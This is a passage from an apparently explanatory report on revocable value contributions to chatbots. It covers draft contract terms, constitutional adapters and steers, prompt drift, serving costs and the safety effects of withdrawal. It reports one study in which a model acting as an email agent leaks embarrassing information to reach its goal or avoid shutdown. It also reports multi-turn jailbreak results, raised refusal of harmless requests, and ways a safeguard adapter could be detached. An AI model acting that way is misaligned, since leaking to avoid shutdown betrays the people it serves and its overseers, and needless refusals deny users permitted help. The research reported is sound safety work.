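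| Evidence | The developer will publish a hash of the base weights before it first attaches the adapter. An independent auditor may inspect the build records and the deployed files. An officer will sign a sworn statement of what the developer deleted, what it kept and why. |
| Exclusions | The promise does not cover outsiders' copies or models, users' own messages, staff decisions influenced by the material, or similar behavior learned from other sources. The developer may keep what the law requires it to keep, but will not use it for training. |
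| Changes | The developer will give 60 days' notice before merging the adapter, publishing it, or training other models on its answers. These terms bind any company that takes over the service. |

The waiting period adapts a voluntary measure that the EDPB suggests for training data. Withdrawal during this period is exact because the developer hasn't trained anything yet. The staged deadlines and sworn statement resemble those in the Everalbum order, which also binds the company's successors and requires a further statement when a legal duty to keep material ends. The developer deletes the original material last because auditors may need it for relearning tests.

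The notice period protects the association from losing its guarantee without knowing it. Merging the adapter and then training further would downgrade the contribution from "exact" to "tests only" in the table of grades. With 60 days' notice, the association could withdraw while exact removal was still possible.

If the developer wants to train the conversations into shared weights, it should change this draft, because it may be unable to replace a large model in 180 days. It could promise to suppress the behavior to within an agreed tolerance, report the test results, and leave the conversations out the next time it trains a model from scratch. That retraining would remove their influence exactly, provided the new model isn't also trained on the old one's answers.

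## Costs to safety and performance

A developer that accepts these terms has to keep the association's adapter separate from the rest of the model while the agreement lasts. That can make the chatbot slower or less capable, and the chatbot may become less safe when the association leaves. Some of the best evidence on these costs comes from *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026), which compares adapters, steering and prompts that all carry values from the same source.

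### One set of values in three media

Claude Opus 5 extracted principles from Claude's constitution, invented situations that tested each principle, and wrote documents in which an AI handles the situation well. About 2,000 of these were conversations with someone who needs difficult advice, and about 16,300 were stories. After filtering, the corpus held 45 million tokens. It contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to do something it would normally refuse).

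A model trained on such documents also learns their style. To separate style from values, Lowet and Kurzeja used nearly the same procedure to build a control corpus of equal size from a handbook on careful work. The handbook covers subjects such as "Mistakes and spoiled work" and says nothing about ethics. They trained one adapter on each corpus and subtracted the control adapter (K) from the constitution adapter (C):

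ΔW = B_C·A_C − B_K·A_K

The model then runs with W + αΔW, where α sets the strength. Each adapter had rank 4, so an operator can store the difference exactly as one rank-8 adapter. That adapter has about 426,000 numbers for a model with four billion weights.

The steering version differs from an ordinary steering vector, which adds the same amount at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a written instruction changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They proposed a steer whose strength depends on the token's own activations h:

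h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Lowet and Kurzeja call this a *ReLU steer* because it uses the function max(0, x), known as a ReLU. If w is (1, 0) and b is −1, the steer adds 2αv to a token with activations (3, 2) and nothing to one with activations (0.5, 4). They trained w, b and v for every layer on each corpus, then subtracted what the control steer adds from what the constitution steer adds. They call the result a *constitutional adapter*, the same name they use when they subtract adapters instead of steers.

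The prompts tested were a short safety instruction and a 7,700-token abridgment of the constitution. Most results are for Qwen3.5-4B, with three training runs of each kind. Results were broadly similar for three other models with up to eight billion weights, though the effects were somewhat smaller and less consistent.

### What the values cost

The hardest tests were two multi-turn attacks, in which another model starts from an innocent topic and works toward a harmful request over many messages. This table shows how often Qwen3.5-4B resisted them and how it scored on four tests of ability, followed by the change in percentage points under each method (averaged over training runs):

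| Method | Multi-turn attacks resisted | Knowledge | Math | Coding | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3% | 74% | 96% | 46% | 78% |
| Constitution adapter alone | +14 | −6 | −2 | −24 | −18 |
| Constitution minus control adapter | +30 | −4 | −2 | −21 | −14 |
| Constitution ReLU steer alone | +16 | −4 | −4 | −10 | −29 |
| Constitution minus control ReLU steer | +30 | −3 | −5 | −8 | −13 |
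| Safety prompt | +4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Constitution prompt | +2 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −7 |

Constitution training alone raised resistance to the attacks by about 15 points, and subtracting the control raised it by about 30. Even with the subtraction, the attacks succeeded about two-thirds of the time. Knowledge and math scores fell little, but the subtracted adapter cut the coding score from 46% to 25%. Lowet and Kurzeja describe the overall loss as moderate, but that understates the loss for anyone who uses the chatbot to write software.

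The constitutional adapters also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points overall. The size of the increase depended heavily on the random seed. On a set of harmless requests with alarming wording, the untreated model refused 5%, and the three subtracted adapters raised this by 7, 16 and 35 points. A developer that retrains a contributor's adapter on the same data could therefore get a noticeably different chatbot.

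These numbers don't isolate the effect of making values removable. Lowet and Kurzeja did not compare their adapters with training all the weights on the same corpus, which might have hurt coding just as much. They also did not test revocation, which would have meant training the model further with an adapter attached and then detaching it. Their design suggests that the developer has to remove the control adapter along with the constitution half of the contribution. Removing only the constitution half would leave the control adapter running in reverse, which made the model easier to attack when used on its own.

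They trained the adapters on the raw base model and then attached them, without further training, to the finished chatbot that the model's maker had built from it. This worked about as well overall as training the adapters directly on the chatbot, though direct training protected better against multi-turn attacks. Exact removal requires the developer to detach the association's adapter during later training. This result favors revocable contributions because it suggests that the adapter could still work when the developer reattaches it.

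### Why written guidance fades

In Lowet and Kurzeja's study, prompts protected the model about as well as adapters did against fixed, single-message attacks. Other researchers have generally found prompts more effective than steering. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) narrowed that gap with better training, and its steered models also resisted jailbreaks that got past written instructions.

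Prompts did much worse in long contexts. Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and one of the fixed attacks. As the inserted text got longer, the prompts protected the model less, until it resisted less often with a system prompt than without one. The protection from adapters and steers, which act at every token, held.

Models probably drift from their instructions in long conversations because their attention is spread over more and more text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work from 2024 that proposed this explanation after finding drift within eight rounds of conversation. In *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), 11 models had to follow rules, such as avoiding pronouns, for 50 turns. With one rule, average accuracy fell by 26%, and the best model's fell by at most 12%. When users added more rules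 along the way, average accuracy fell by 63%.

Some recent models follow rules almost as consistently at the end of shorter conversations as they do near the start. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested seven models over 12 turns and found an average success rate of 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. One model did far worse, at 62.4% overall. In 89% of the failures they audited, the model could still state the rule it was breaking. The hospice association therefore can't confirm that a chatbot follows its handbook by asking the chatbot to recite it.

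Written guidance can also disappear when a conversation grows too long, because many systems replace the older part with a summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as "never email outside the company", and none broke them while the rules were in view. After one summary, the models broke them 30% of the time. In a separate test on company policies, violations did not rise for rules in a system message that the software preserved, but they rose by 45 points for rules stored as memory notes and by 33 for rules that arrived through a tool. A handbook passage that the chatbot retrieved early in a conversation could disappear in the same way.

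Repeating the guidance is a remedy that takes few tokens. Chen restored full compliance by reinserting the rule after each summary, which took about 47 tokens. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found that long programming sessions changed how 17 of 23 models described themselves, and that one short reminder usually restored the original manner. A developer that stores contributions as text should therefore set aside tokens for reminders, and stop sending a contributor's reminders when that contributor leaves.

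### The running costs of separate modules

Adapters take up little memory. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) reports that 260 adapters for an eight-billion-weight Llama model needed 6.8 gigabytes, or 22% of the model's size. At that rate, ten contributors' adapters would add less than 1%. Loading an adapter that isn't already on the graphics processor takes about 28 to 45 milliseconds, according to *Predictive-LoRA* (2025).

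The delay on every token matters more. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-64 adapter adds only about 3% more arithmetic, but it runs as a series of small steps that each take time to start. In *EpiLoRA*, Tran and Yu (2026) measured the delay from one such adapter on an eight-billion-weight Qwen model answering a single request. The delay was 16% when the base model used 16-bit numbers, 26% with 8-bit numbers and 43% with 4-bit numbers. Lower precision speeds up the base model but not the adapter, so the adapter takes up a larger share of the total time. Their software starts the adapter's first step early and overlaps it with the base model's work. On one type of processor, this cut the time per token by up to 24% compared with the fastest standard setup.

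Ten contributors don't have to cause ten such delays. If every user gets the same contributions, the operator can join the adapters side by side, as Lowet and Kurzeja did with two:

B₁A₁ + … + B₁₀A₁₀ = [B₁ … B₁₀] · [A₁; …; A₁₀]

The operator can run ten rank-8 adapters as one rank-80 adapter, and remove a contributor by deleting that contributor's columns of matrix B and rows of matrix A. Merging all ten into the base model avoids the delay of running a separate adapter. When someone leaves, the operator can rebuild the merged model from the saved base and the other nine adapters. But merging can lose part of each contribution to rounding, and more can be lost when the base model's number format is coarser.

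Serving is slower if the operator uses different adapters for different requests, for example by running the association's adapter only for questions about end-of-life care. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of 62 papers, notes that text cached under one adapter can't be reused under another. The system would have to reprocess a long conversation when the topic changes from insurance to chemotherapy. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) adds that requests to small adapters slow down when the same machine also serves large ones.

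Separation also limits what a model can learn, because a module trained alone can't build on other contributors' material. For instance, FlexOlmo scored 3.7 points lower than a jointly trained model given the same data. GRAM avoids some of this loss by training all its modules in one run, but it doesn't fully isolate them.

### A budget for withdrawals

Suppose a developer has ten contributors, and each has a 5% chance of withdrawing in a year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten stay for the year is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one withdrawal is about 40%. The expected number of withdrawals is 0.5 a year.

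Suppose also that one retraining costs 100 units and that answering users' questions costs 1,000 units a year. The developer's choices then compare as follows:

| Policy | Expected yearly cost | Wait before removal |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain after each withdrawal | 50 | One retraining |
| Retrain at year's end if anyone has left | 40 | About six months, plus one retraining |
| Keep modules separate, adding 2% to the cost of each query | 20 | Minutes |
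| Keep modules separate, adding 16% | 160 | Minutes |

Separate modules cost less than retraining after each withdrawal only if they add less than 5% to the cost of a query. Batching withdrawals saves little with ten contributors because two rarely leave in the same year. With a hundred, the developer would expect five withdrawals a year, and retraining after each would cost 500 units, compared with about 99 for a yearly batch. If the developer builds a new model every year anyway, it can leave out the withdrawn material at almost no extra cost, and the main disadvantage for the contributor is having to wait for the next model.

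Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, measure the same trade-off by the number of queries a service answers per deletion request. They compared a fine-tuned model with one that read two removable examples before each question. On a set of sports questions, retraining took about 71 trillion operations, and the examples added 13.7 billion to each query. At these figures, retraining takes less compute if the service answers more than about 5,200 queries between deletion requests. They also found that SISA, the sharding method, quadruples the compute per query when it uses four shards.

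In the hypothetical budget, withdrawals are two years apart on average. A service with a million relevant queries a month would answer 24 million in that time, so even a small overhead per query adds up. But retraining a large chatbot takes far more compute than retraining Muresanu and colleagues' model, so each developer has to do this calculation with its own numbers. For a busy service, speed may be the better argument for separate modules, since a contributor that has lost trust in the developer will not want to wait six months.

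The assumption that contributors leave independently may also be wrong. If the developer caused a scandal, several might leave together. Removing their values would take only one retraining, but the developer could lose most of its contributed values in the same week.

### When the contribution is a safeguard

The strongest objection to revocable values is that revoking them could make a model less safe. In another of Lowet and Kurzeja's tests, the model acted as a company's email agent and could leak embarrassing information to achieve its goal or avoid being shut down. It leaked in 39% of responses on its own and in about 3% with a constitutional adapter. If the adapter's contributor withdrew it, the leaks would presumably return. The same problem applies to BAR's safety expert, which raised the BAR model's safety score by about 19 points.

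People other than the contributor could also switch off the intervention. Someone might steal the association's password, or a dishonest employee might detach the adapter. Anyone running a downloaded copy could leave out the adapter file, whereas removing a safeguard from shared weights takes further training or editing. Lowet and Kurzeja propose their adapters only for models that a provider runs itself, and they did not test them against attackers who could inspect or alter the adapter.

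A developer can reduce both risks by keeping essential safeguards out of revocable modules. It would use its own material to train fixed minimum safeguards into the shared weights, covering matters such as weapons and users in immediate danger, and then test the model with every contribution switched off. Chen's results offer some support for this. When summaries erased written rules, violations rose by 50 points for company policies but only 6 points for rules that models already tend to follow from training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

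The developer also has to test the minimum with the contributions switched on, because even a contribution with harmless content can weaken it. Lowet and Kurzeja's control adapters and steers dealt only with careful work, yet they lowered resistance to one fixed attack by roughly 40 points, so withdrawing such a contribution would make the model safer.

For safeguards above the minimum, the developer can prepare a replacement before it removes the original. If the association's adapter makes the chatbot careful about morphine doses, the developer could commission new examples from pharmacists and train a second adapter on them. It must not train the replacement on the chatbot's existing answers, because those answers would pass on the association's influence. Because adapters trained on the same data can differ so much, the developer should test the replacement before relying on it.

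The developer can remove the adapter in stages. It might detach the adapter for 1% of conversations first, or lower the adapter's strength, α, from 1 to 0 over several days while watching for unsafe answers. Lowet and Kurzeja found that the tradeoff between protection and unnecessary refusals changed fairly smoothly as the strength varied between 0.5 and 1.25. That suggests a gradual reduction would not cause a sudden jump, although nobody has tried one on a live service.

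To guard against impostors, the association could register signing keys for three officers when it joins. The developer could then act only on requests that two of them have signed, after calling the association on a known number to confirm. Even genuine deletion requests can be abused, so the developer should also check what a removal would do before carrying it out.

### Whether these limits empty the right to revoke

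A developer could use any of these protections as an excuse to keep the contribution. It could say that the replacement isn't ready, find a problem at each stage, or declare that asking about a patient's wishes is part of the safety minimum. The association could then only request revocation, and the developer would decide whether to agree.

To prevent endless delay, the draft terms give the developer seven days to detach the adapter, including any staged removal. If the replacement isn't ready by then, the developer should detach the adapter anyway and restrict the service, for example by having the chatbot refer questions about morphine doses to a pharmacist. Users would temporarily get less help, but the developer would bear the consequences of being unprepared. It could avoid them by training and testing a replacement before the association's adapter goes into use. With ten contributors,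 it might need ten replacements, and the budget above doesn't include that cost.

The safety minimum is harder to limit. If it already includes asking what the patient wants, users may notice almost no change when the association leaves. That alone doesn't break the agreement, since the draft terms exclude similar behavior learned from other sources. The promise would mean little if the developer had built the minimum from the association's conversations, or expanded it after learning that the association planned to leave. A developer can guard against both by publishing what the minimum covers before anyone contributes, recording the data behind it, and letting an independent reviewer decide on later additions.

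Some contributions may be too important to be revocable. Suppose a crisis line supplies conversations that teach the chatbot to recognize when someone is about to attempt suicide, and nobody else has comparable material. If the crisis line revoked them, restricting the service wouldn't make up for the loss, because people in crisis may write to a chatbot about anything. The developer should accept such material only if it can keep it permanently, and should explain this before the crisis line hands it over. Some organizations will refuse, and the chatbot may be worse as a result. But if the developer promises revocation to get the conversations and later cites safety to keep them, the crisis line never really had the right to withdraw them.
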